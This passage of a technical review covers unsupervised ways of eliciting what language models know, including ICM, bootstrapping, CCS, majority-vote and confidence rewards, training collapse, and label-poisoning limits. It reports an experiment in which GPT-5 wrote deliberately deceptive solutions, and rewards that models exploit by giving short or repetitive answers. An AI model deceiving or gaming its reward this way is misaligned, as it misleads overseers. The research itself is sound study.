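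A better method, bootstrapping, asks the model for labels, puts some of them in the next prompt as examples, and repeats. Shrivastava and colleagues combined it with a rule that removed contradictions after each round:

| Method | Share of gap recovered by prompting | Share recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping without contradictions | 83–100% | 91–99% |

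Bootstrapping never computes mutual predictability, but it may increase it indirectly, because the model takes earlier labels into account when choosing each new one. Coherence could therefore still explain the results. The results also show that these benchmarks are too easy to demonstrate the value of ICM's elaborate search.

The simple methods fell behind when there was more data. Wen and colleagues had used about 2,000 training examples per task. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels became roughly 10 percentage points more accurate, while the unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. A few thousand labels may mainly help a model use what it knows, but a larger set of correct labels can teach it something new, which its own labels can't do. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM on a dataset this large.

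They also raised doubts about some of ICM's original results:

- **Leaked answers.** For TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues defined consistency using the correct labels. Answers with the same correct label had to receive the same predicted label, so if one was obviously false, the algorithm could also mark less obvious ones as false.
- **Prompt format.** The original prompts ended in a stray space, which may have lowered the scores that ICM had to beat. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% with no examples at all, compared with roughly 65% in the original study. Much of the advantage over people was therefore available without any search.
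- **Failed replication.** When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled 256 examples. On the gender task it peaked at about 65%. They had confirmed their settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

Stopping the Alpaca run at its peak would have required correct labels to locate it. ICM is also slow, because the model must re-evaluate all the existing labels for every new one. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

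### Coherence as a regulariser

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n | answers 1 to n − 1).

If the order of the answers doesn't matter, χ is the logarithm of their joint probability, and −χ is the number of bits needed to store them. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

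The most coherent set of answers can differ from the most probable answer to each question. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Of the other 70%, who never use mayonnaise, half put mustard on burgers and half put something else. Independently, half of them dip their fries in ketchup and half in something else. Taken separately, mustard is more common than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more common than mayonnaise on fries, both by 35% to 30%. But only 17.5% of people choose mustard and ketchup together, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers.

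In machine learning, a regulariser is a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its data with an overly complicated rule. Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence can play this role when a learner also has N correct labels for randomly chosen questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers over all the questions differs from its accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

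√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, if a set of answers takes 20 bits to store, its true accuracy is within about 15 percentage points of its accuracy on the labelled questions. At 500 bits the margin is 71 points, which is nearly useless. A learner should therefore prefer answers that match the labels and take few bits to store.

The number of bits depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, which Qiu and colleagues call the prior. Their main theorem shows that the prior with the smallest KL divergence from the process that generates the correct answers gives the highest guaranteed accuracy in very unlucky cases. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available approximation to this prior. They acknowledge that this prior maximises only a lower bound on accuracy, which may be loose, and that they have not compared coherence with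 other regularisers in experiments.

Another assumption is that the order of the examples doesn't affect their joint probability, which is only roughly true of prompting and fine-tuning. More importantly, a pretrained model approximates what people write, so a mistake people often repeat can take few bits to store, as the consistent false rules did in Krestnikov's experiments.

ICM also works without the N labels that the theorem needs, and the theorem's margin of error grows without limit as N approaches zero. Qiu and colleagues reply that the prior already contains the labels, because the model learned from them during pretraining. They conjecture that maximising coherence alone then has the same effect as maximising accuracy minus the penalty, if the number of new questions is right for the amount of relevant pretraining data. Their argument assumes that a model's total training loss grows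 in proportion to its number of errors, and that averages over questions stabilise as the number of questions grows. They warn that the loss of accuracy could be arbitrarily large if the new questions concern a niche that pretraining barely covered.

In their small experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, each time using some of its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round required the correct answers. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, inaccurate pattern, so the researchers drew half of the new answers from the model's original predictions.

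In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions and deliberately deceptive ones to groups of about five related mathematics problems. A very small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one separately, but the honest solutions gained more probability when it scored them together. Qiu and colleagues conclude that making many related answers jointly plausible is equivalent to being truthful. The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim, because GPT-5 wasn't told to make its false solutions agree with one another. Solutions that all followed the same false rule might have gained as much probability as the honest ones.

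They also consider the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent. They answer that most such theories conflict with the pretraining data and so start with low coherence, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth.

### Features more salient than truth

The benchmarks that ICM did well on had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, a right answer to every question, and no competing feature more salient than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed each of these advantages in turn and tested CCS, bootstrapping and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it takes less compute, so ICM itself might have done better or worse.

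To add a salient but irrelevant feature to GSM8K, the researchers gave the model one right and one wrong solution to each problem and altered the prompt to favour one at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as the favoured solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how strongly the model represents the irrelevant feature.

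Naturally occurring features caused similar trouble. One dataset had political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When prompted about political leaning, every method gave answers that matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. All but one type of method did the same even when prompted about accuracy. On a set of online comments, nearly all the methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when prompted about explicitness.

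These results give less reason to expect that a clear question will direct the search to the right concept. In the four-claim example, the word "harmless" was enough to select the correct labelling, but only because no other concept competed with it.

### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Someone looking for malicious computer commands will usually have far more safe examples than malicious ones. This creates a problem for CCS, which subtracts the average activations from each group of statements. Suppose one component of the activations is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. In a balanced set its average is 0, so the subtraction changes nothing. If 99% of the "safe" statements are true, the average is 0.98, and the component shrinks to 0.02 for nearly every example, or to 0 if all of the statements are true.

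Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten commands. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researchers say that performance was low even on balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length.

On GSM8K, CCS got worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected. But when all of them were wrong, it did at least as well as on balanced data. The subtraction should have removed the truth in that case too, so this explanation is incomplete.

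For the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun laws. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate ones to the opinions. They measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from within the mathematics examples. The share is 50% if the scores for both kinds of claim have the same distribution, and close to 100% if only the mathematics scores vary.

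Some methods separated correct from incorrect mathematics well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but the share was below 60% for every method that lacked correct labels for the task. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS learned to tell mathematics from politics, a distinction that is as consistent as truth and probably easier to find in such a mixed dataset. Real datasets would rarely mix two such different kinds of question, but they may well contain questions with no agreed answer.

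### Ensembles and easy labelled tasks

Canavan and colleagues also tested two remedies. One was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some would track the truth even if the most salient feature was something else. In one version, the probes were directions along which the model's activations varied most, and each probe's vote was reversed if it mostly disagreed with those already counted. Only ensembles of this type gave answers about political statements that matched factual accuracy better than political leaning. They did not have the same success with the online comments.

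The other remedy was to train a probe on an easy task with known answers, in this case claims about which of two numbers is larger, and apply it to the hard task. This needs a small trusted set, but the set doesn't have to cover the hard questions. The probe never trains on the hard data, so an imbalance in that data can't affect it. On the malicious commands, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With the 8-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.67, lower than the 0.75 that CCS could reach on balanced data.

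The researchers also combined the remedies by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons got about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. In another combination, they added the loss on the easy task to the CCS loss. These methods sometimes helped, but none worked reliably on all three kinds of problem.

Even these results somewhat overstate how well the unsupervised probes work, because Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". Someone using the methods on questions that people can't answer would have no such labels, and couldn't tell whether an ensemble was measuring factual accuracy, as it did with the political statements, or another feature, as it did with the online comments.

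## Training on a model's agreement with itself

ICM searches for a coherent set of labels and then trains a model on those labels. A model can also keep relabelling its data as it trains, by answering each question several times and learning from the answer it gives most often. Researchers have tried this mainly on mathematics, where a program can easily compare final answers.

The method is a form of reinforcement learning. A model writes several responses to a question, each response gets a score called a reward, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Researchers who have an answer key can set the reward to 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a key, they calculate the reward from the model's own responses or probabilities.

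### Majority votes and confidence as rewards

The most common choice replaces the answer key with a majority-vote label:

reward = 1 if the response gives the most frequent answer in its group, otherwise 0.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets 12 five times, 10 twice and 15 once. If responses that match the most common answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the average reward is 5/8 = 0.625. Training then makes each response that ends in 12 more likely, with a weight of 0.375, and each of the others less likely, with a weight of 0.625. If the correct answer is 10, the model becomes less likely to give it. If all eight responses agree, each reward equals the average, and the question has no effect on training.

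Other methods reward the model's confidence, which doesn't require comparing final answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rewards. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the response, pₜ is the model's prediction for token t, and U is the distribution that gives every possible token the same probability.

| Reward | Formula |
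|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ) |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ ln pₜ(chosen token) |
| Probability | product of pₜ(chosen token) over all tokens |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL divergence of pₜ from U, computed as Σ U ln(U/pₜ) |

All four tend to rise as the model's predictions become more concentrated, whether or not the final answer is right.

### Sharpening

He and colleagues analyse a standard version of reinforcement learning in which the model maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from its previous version. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it was. If the majority answer currently has probability p, the best possible update raises it to

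p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the factor e^(1/β) is about 2.72. A majority answer with probability 0.40 can rise to 1.09/1.69 ≈ 0.64 after one step, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a wrong majority answer gains as much as a right one.

Each of these steps multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72, even though the model's agreement with itself is not independent evidence.

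The values 0.64 and 0.83 are upper bounds, because one training step normally moves the model only part of the way to the best update. A small β makes the bound nearly useless. He and colleagues tried β = 0.005, which gives a factor of e^200, and most of their runs had no KL penalty. They also measured the effect directly by training on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 responses per step. The majority answer's share of the responses started at 7–15%, reached 18–40% by the tenth step and exceeded 98% by the fiftieth.

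The sharpening theorem of He et al. shows that if the majority answer never changes and every step of this process makes at least some minimum progress, the probability of the majority answer approaches 1. The responses that lead to that answer keep the relative probabilities they had at the start. He et al. prove this for majority votes and sketch a similar argument for most of the confidence rewards.

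Sharpening can improve accuracy without adding any knowledge. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, the right answer is the most common one and has a probability of 0.5. On the other 40, a wrong answer is the most common, and the right one has a probability of 0.2. Before sharpening, a single response is right 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38% of the time. After complete sharpening, the model always gets the first 60 questions right and the other 40 wrong, so its accuracy is 60%. Sharpening can't raise it further because, by the theorem, the most common answer to each question stays the same.

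### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with eight responses to each. On three sets of competition problems, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

They tried to prevent this collapse by changing the sampling temperature, the number of responses, the number of problems in each update and the KL penalty. Performance still eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Using more responses made the vote more reliable but made the model collapse sooner. With 32 responses per problem, it collapsed within 180 steps, while with eight or fewer it stayed stable for a full pass.

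The rewards failed in different ways. The probability reward led to very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.00003. The two entropy rewards led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

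*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with three confidence rewards. Base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes below their starting accuracy, but a model specialised in mathematics kept improving. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and only a little from better reasoning. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a model reconsidering, became rarer during training.

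To look at sharpening more closely, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. On 22 of them, training only reinforced the model's initial preference, right or wrong. On the other three, the model's preference changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

In runs of 600 steps, training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He et al. suggest that a model trained on only a few problems memorises their answers without changing much else. In one test, the model's majority answer was initially wrong on nearly all of the 32 training problems. Training reinforced those wrong answers, yet the model still got better at two sets of competition problems. Sharpening the model's answers to each training problem separately can't explain this improvement, because the model never trained on the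 competition problems.

He and colleagues also propose choosing models for ordinary reinforcement learning by how long they take to collapse. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from training on correct answers. They present this as a test that needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from an answer key, so someone without a key would need another way to recognise collapse.

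### Errors across a whole batch

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that a majority vote among a model's responses is often more accurate after training than before. For example, TTRL, an earlier method that trains on majority votes, raised a mathematics model's majority-vote accuracy from 66.4% to 85.2% on a standard test. This would not happen if training only sharpened the model's initial answer to each problem. Wilson and colleagues argue that the improvement on one problem comes from training on others.

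A training step adds up the gradients from every problem in a batch and uses the sum to update the model's parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of a wrong label therefore depends mostly on how it combines with the other errors in the batch.

Suppose a batch has 100 problems, and each would push the model one unit in a common, useful direction if its label were correct. Twenty labels are wrong, and each adds an error of three units at right angles to that direction. The squared length of the combined error is

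|Σ eᵢ|² = Σ |eᵢ|² + Σ eᵢ·eⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different errors. If the errors are independent, the products in this sum are positive about as often as they are negative, and they average zero. The squared length is then about 20 × 9 = 180, so the combined error is about 13 units long. If the errors all point the same way, each of the 20 × 19 = 380 products is 9. The squared length is 180 + 3,420 = 3,600, and the combined error is 60 units long.

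| Problems in the batch | Correct update | 20% independent errors | 20% shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 13 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 134 | 6,000 |

Independent errors grow with the square root of the batch size, while the correct update grows in proportion to it. In the larger batch, the independent errors turn the update by less than 1°, but the shared errors turn it by 31° at either size. In general, shared errors leave a sideways error in large batches equal to this fraction of the correct update:

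ε × (sₑ/s) × √(ρₑ/ρ).

Here ε is the share of problems with wrong labels, sₑ and s are the typical sizes of the errors and the correct pushes, and ρₑ and ρ measure how well each set agrees in direction. In the example, the fraction is 0.2 × 3 × 1 = 0.6.

Wrong labels can also push directly against the correct update. Suppose a grader marks each response right or wrong, and each mark flips independently with probability ε. A response that deserves a reward of r then gets an average reward of

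(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = (1 − 2ε)r + ε.

The final ε has no effect because training compares each reward with the group's average. The average update keeps its direction, but its length is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If 20% of the marks are wrong, the average update is 60% as long as it would be with no wrong marks.

### Measuring the direction of an update

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five language models by calculating how each response would change the model's parameters under different rewards. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Even two updates based on correct answers have a cosine below 1 if they come from different problems. Wilson and colleagues corrected for this by splitting the problems into two halves and computing

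alignment = X / √(YZ).

Alignment is X/√(YZ), where X compares an update under the tested reward with a correct-answer update from the other half, Y compares correct-answer updates from the two halves, and Z compares updates under the tested reward from the two halves. For majority votes on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the alignment was 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831) ≈ 1.00, so the average update pointed in the correct direction. It was between 0.99 and 1.02 on all five models, although sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

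They then corrupted the correct marks on the same responses, either by flipping marks at random or by applying a shared rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right.

| Marks flipped | Alignment, random flips | Alignment, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same number by a shared rule mostly destroyed it. Flipping 30% by the rule made the update point slightly away from the correct one. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these responses, but its errors on different problems were almost as unrelated as those of a random reward.

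Rewards that favour one kind of response on every problem did worse than majority votes. Self-certainty had an alignment of 0.90, or 0.97 after correcting for length, and rewarding length alone gave −0.42. This fits the failures He and colleagues saw, where the probability reward favoured short answers on every problem.

The main measurements leave out problems on which every response was right or every response was wrong, because an answer key produces no update from them. Majority voting often does produce one, since one wrong answer can still be more common than the others. When Wilson and colleagues put these problems back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the alignment stayed close to 1, but the part of a single batch's update perpendicular to the correct update grew from 43% to 75% of the correct update's length.

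In an actual training run with Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 of the measurable problems in the first batch had a wrong majority answer. The batch as a whole still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them. The effect also extended to problems outside the training data. Of 66 difficult test problems that started with a wrong majority answer, 13 (20%) had a right one after 20 steps, compared with about 7% from the randomness of voting alone. The sharpening theorem doesn't apply to these problems because it assumes that the majority answer never changes.

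### Why correct answers still led to a better model

Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, one with majority votes and one with correct answers. After 20 steps, they tested both on 500 mathematics problems.

| | Gain in accuracy of a single response | Accuracy by majority of 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 74.7% |
| Majority-vote training | +23.7 points | 77.2% |
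| Correct-answer training | +26.2 points | 84.5% |

The model trained on majority votes became much more likely to give its most common answer, but its most common answers improved much less. At step 20, the average majority-vote update still pointed in the correct direction.

One reason this can happen is that the alignment compares two updates to the same model, which has been trained on majority votes so far. One update comes from majority votes and the other from correct answers. By then, the copy trained on correct answers has different weights, so it writes different responses and learns from those.

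Alignment also describes the average direction, while each training step uses a limited number of problems. In one batch at the start, the majority-vote update was about 22° away from the correct one, and at step 20 it was 14°. The limited batch size is probably not the main cause of the gap, because doubling the batch from 256 problems to 512 did not clearly close it.

Small errors can also build up over the steps of a run, just as they can over the problems in a batch. Across nine steps, the errors had an average cosine of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for correct updates. If these cosines stay constant and each step's error is a quarter as long as its correct update, the accumulated error settles at about 0.25 × √(0.03/0.40) ≈ 7% of the accumulated correct change. More steps would not average it out, but 7% may be too little to explain the whole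 gap.

The labels also need to be updated as the model changes. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses using votes from the original model. These labels were almost as accurate as those from the current model's votes, with the majority correct on 33% of problems rather than 35%. But they delivered only 63% of the correct part of the update, compared with 98% for the current votes.

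### Why more problems can cause collapse

He and colleagues found that majority voting became less safe as the training set grew, even though independent errors average out in a large batch. Ding (2026) explains this in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* with a simple model of N yes-or-no problems. Each problem has its own parameter, and one shared parameter moves all the answers towards "yes" or "no" together. In a language model, the shared parameter might correspond to a preference for a certain number or answer format.

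Suppose the model answers each problem three times and rewards the majority. If "yes" has probability p, the average push towards "yes" is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

If a model leans towards "yes" on one problem and equally towards "no" on another, their updates to the shared parameter cancel. The table shows what happens if something shifts both answers slightly towards "yes".

| | Probabilities of "yes" after the nudge | Pushes towards "yes" | Total |
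|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided (0.60 and 0.40 before) | 0.65 and 0.45 | +0.068 and −0.025 | +0.04 |
| Confident (0.95 and 0.05 before) | 0.96 and 0.06 | +0.035 and −0.050 | −0.01 |

The undecided pair amplifies the nudge, while the confident pair counteracts it. The switch from amplifying to counteracting happens when the favoured answer has a probability of about 0.79. The problems therefore keep their separate answers if the model becomes confident about them quickly. If it stays undecided for long enough, the shared preference grows until every problem has the same answer.

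More problems slow down the first process but not the second. With 1,000 problems, training returns to each one a tenth as often as with 100, so each takes ten times as many steps to become confident. The shared parameter meanwhile receives a push at every step. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

N ≈ 2.6 / (λ² ln[0.096/F₀]),

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter, F₀ is the size of the push at the start, 0.096 is the largest possible push, and 2.6 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and problems that start at 0.62 or 0.38, F₀ is about 0.058 and the formula gives roughly 500 problems. The simulations put the threshold at 536. This is close to the range where He and colleagues saw collapse begin, but only because of the chosen λ, which nobody has measured in a language model.

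Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Runs collapsed more often when there were more training problems and when the starting model was less confident. A version of the network with no shared direction never collapsed. When Ding added a shared direction back, runs collapsed again, and nearly all of them did when it was strong. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in a small network.

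The theory was less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Predictions based on the starting network ranked the risk of collapse well (AUROC 0.87), but they were right about whether collapse was likely in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting that it was. The theory predicted almost no amplification for one group of 42 runs, but 17 of them collapsed. Such errors occur partly because training can change how strongly problems affect one another.

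Ding tried to prevent collapse by adding a bonus for balancing "yes" and "no" answers across the batch. The answers stayed balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the sums. A learner that checked only for identical answers would not have detected this failure.

### Can both accounts be right?

The accounts of Wilson and colleagues and of He and colleagues can both be right if shared errors start small and grow. The training runs of Wilson and colleagues lasted 26 steps and used about 6,700 problems. The most stable run of He and colleagues used around 64,000 problems, counting repeats, before it collapsed. An error that barely affects any early update could become serious over a run that long, and the small cosine of 0.03 between errors at different steps does not rule this out.

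The effects of batch size and dataset size are also compatible. A larger batch makes each update less noisy, so the shared preference starts smaller, while a larger dataset gives it more time to grow. Larger batches helped in Ding's simulations, as Wilson and colleagues would expect, but not by much. Increasing the batch size from 8 to 128 raised the critical number of problems from 355 to 765.

Wilson and colleagues also expect repeated training on the same problems to cause trouble as errors accumulate. The results on small datasets count against this, at least in some cases. In the 32-problem runs, the model trained on each problem 600 times without collapsing. Once the model gives a problem the same answer every time, all the responses get the average reward, and training on that problem no longer changes the parameters. Ding's theory uses the same effect, since problems the model answers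 confidently no longer amplify a shared preference.

This reconciliation is still a hypothesis, because Ding didn't test pretrained language models and Wilson and colleagues didn't follow their runs to collapse. To test it, someone would need to track how errors align across problems during a long run and check whether the alignment grows before accuracy falls. The starting model's entropy might also have two effects that are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence rewards help high-entropy models most at the beginning, while Ding's theory implies that these models are also the most likely to collapse later.

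### A consistency reward with known rules

Majority voting relies on the assumption that repeated answers to one question should agree. Answers to different questions can also have a known relationship. If a photograph shows a chair to the left of a lamp, its mirror image shows the chair to the right. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) used such relationships to train models on images without labelled answers.

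In one study, a model answered true-or-false questions about which object in a photograph was further left, closer to the camera, larger, or nearer to a third object. The researchers then changed the image or the wording in ways that had a known effect on the answer. Cropping the photograph without removing either object should leave the answer the same, and swapping the objects' names should reverse it. The model received a reward of 1 if its answers before and after the change had the right relationship, and 0 otherwise.

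The model answered each version of a question eight times, so the answers could be paired in different ways. With random pairing, a model that guesses gets an average reward of 0.5, because half its pairs are consistent by chance. Uscidda and colleagues instead chose the pairing with the fewest consistent pairs, which reduces a guessing model's expected reward to about 0.2. In training on single tasks, this choice raised average accuracy from 74.7% to 76.8%.

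They also trained a model on all four tasks together and compared it with models trained by reinforcement learning on labels, some of which they had flipped at random.

| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 60.6% |
| Consistency, no labels | 83.8% |
| Correct labels | 86.5% |
| 10% of labels wrong | 84.1% |
| 20% of labels wrong | 82.6% |
| 30% of labels wrong | 79.6% |
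| 40% of labels wrong | 76.4% |

The consistency reward overtook supervised training once 20% of the labels were wrong. The errors were independent, so according to Wilson and colleagues the average update should point in the right direction. But the update also becomes shorter and noisier, and training lasted a fixed number of steps, so accuracy could still suffer. Uscidda and colleagues expect shared errors to do more damage and move the crossover below 20%, but they didn't test this.

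The comparison depends on outside information, because people decided in advance how each change should affect the answer. But that information doesn't determine which answers are true, because reversing every answer would leave the score unchanged, as with CCS. The method therefore works only because the pretrained model already tends to use "left" and "right" correctly.

Uscidda and colleagues also tried counting objects, where none of the changes should affect the answer. The model trained with the consistency reward scored 68.3%, and the model trained on correct counts scored 68.8%. The score gives partial credit for near misses, and the correct counts ranged only from two to five. If those counts were equally common, a model that always answered "three" would score about 71% and also be perfectly consistent. The counting result is therefore much weaker evidence than the results on left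 and right, where a model that always gave the same answer would fail whenever the answer should reverse.

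## How much outside information is needed

Reversing every answer changes neither the consistency score of Uscidda and colleagues nor the CCS loss. Any learner that relies only on internal signals can face a tie like this and needs outside information to break it. One reliable fact is sometimes enough, but in other cases each question needs its own.

### Two mushroom guides

Suppose a dataset contains 100 mushrooms with labels from two field guides, one always right and the other always wrong.

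| | 25 brown caps | 25 white caps |
|---|---|---|
| Forest guide | Edible | Poisonous |
| River guide | Poisonous | Edible |

Without information about which guide each label came from, a model gives every label a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 on all 100 mushrooms. Adding that information lets the model predict every label, which brings its loss close to zero on all of them. The labels within each guide predict one another perfectly, and a majority vote is tied.

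More elaborate measurements have the same problem. If we swap "edible" and "poisonous" in all 100 labels, each guide gets the other's labels, and the dataset is otherwise unchanged. Any score that depends only on how the labels fit the mushrooms and one another must therefore be the same for both guides.

The dataset is the same whichever guide is right. A learner that chooses arbitrarily, for example by always trusting the guide that lists brown caps as edible, would therefore make the same choice in both cases and be wrong in one. Even a million mushrooms labelled this way would not break the tie.

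The competing labels don't have to be opposites. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers people who rate the quality of many items. If fewer than half the raters are reliable, dishonest ones can copy the reliable raters' pattern of scores but assign the scores to different items. Nobody can then use the ratings alone to tell the two groups apart.

### What breaks the tie

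A learner can break the tie if it has the information that most of the labels are right. If 60 labels came from the Forest guide and 40 from the River guide, it would then choose the Forest guide. But the dataset would look the same if the 40 were right, so this information has to come from outside the dataset.

Prior knowledge can also help. Suppose a learner has read about other mushrooms and starts out 80% sure that the Forest guide is right. The 100 labels are equally probable whichever guide is right, so the learner stays 80% sure after seeing them. In ICM, the pretrained model supplies this kind of knowledge. Knowing that the Forest guide has been reliable on other subjects would help in the same way.

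A direct test is often better. If a chemist's test is right 90% of the time and shows that a brown cap is edible, a learner that started undecided becomes 90% sure that the Forest guide is right. Three independent tests with the same result would make it 99.9% sure.

One test can settle all 100 labels only because each guide is entirely right or entirely wrong. If a guide could be right about brown caps and wrong about white ones, testing brown caps would tell you nothing about the white ones. CCS is an extreme case, because Farquhar and colleagues showed that any set of yes-or-no answers can reach the lowest possible loss. For 100 questions, 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers are tied, and a trusted answer to one question settles only that question. A simple probe can't produce most of these sets, so in practice the answers CCS selects depend heavily on which sets the probe can produce.

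### How many labels are needed to name the groups?

The number of trusted labels a learner needs depends on how many labellings remain possible. If every labelling is possible, unlabelled examples barely help. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theoretical results, describes a proof of this for a finite set of possible inputs.

Far fewer labels are needed if the examples fall into known groups and only the groups' names are missing. The survey gives a result by Castelli and Cover for two classes. With n labels, the error above that of the best possible classifier is at most roughly

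(2√(μ(1 − μ)) × ∫√(f₁f₂))ⁿ,

where μ is the share of examples in the first class, and f₁ and f₂ are the distributions of the two classes. If the classes are equally common bell curves with centres two standard deviations apart, the quantity in brackets is about 0.61. Ten labels then reduce the bound to about 0.007.

With more classes, the learner has to match each group to a name. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (Dan, Leqi and colleagues, 2018) shows that K classes require on the order of K log K labels. One reason is that randomly chosen labels often fall in groups that already have a name. If all groups are equally common, it takes about 29 random labels on average to cover ten groups and about 519 to cover 100.

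These results assume that the groups match the classes. If the mushrooms cluster by cap colour but their gills determine whether they are poisonous, naming the clusters won't help. The survey warns that learners usually can't verify such assumptions. But a learner with some extra labelled examples can use them to choose how much to rely on the clusters, if at all.

### A limit on malicious errors

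Even when most examples are clean, an attacker can create a tie in the part of the data that matters. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study an attacker who knows the truth and can replace each example with probability β. They prove that, in general, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches

ε / (1 + ε).

For an error of 10%, the limit is about 9.1%. This limit holds however much data and computing power the learner has, provided at least two of the candidate rules conflict in a certain way.

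Four kinds of mushroom can illustrate the proof. Under both possible rules, brown ones are edible and spotted ones are poisonous. Under rule 1, red ones are edible and white ones are poisonous, while rule 2 reverses this. Whichever rule is true, 90% of edible mushrooms are brown and 90% of poisonous ones are spotted, with red and white making up the rest.

The learner can ask for edible or poisonous examples. If rule 1 is true, the attacker inserts white mushrooms among the edible examples and red ones among the poisonous examples. If rule 2 is true, the attacker does the opposite. With β = 9.1%, the learner receives these edible examples:

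| Kind | Rule 1 is true | Rule 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Red | 9.1%, all genuine | 9.1%, all planted |
| White | 9.1%, all planted | 9.1%, all genuine |

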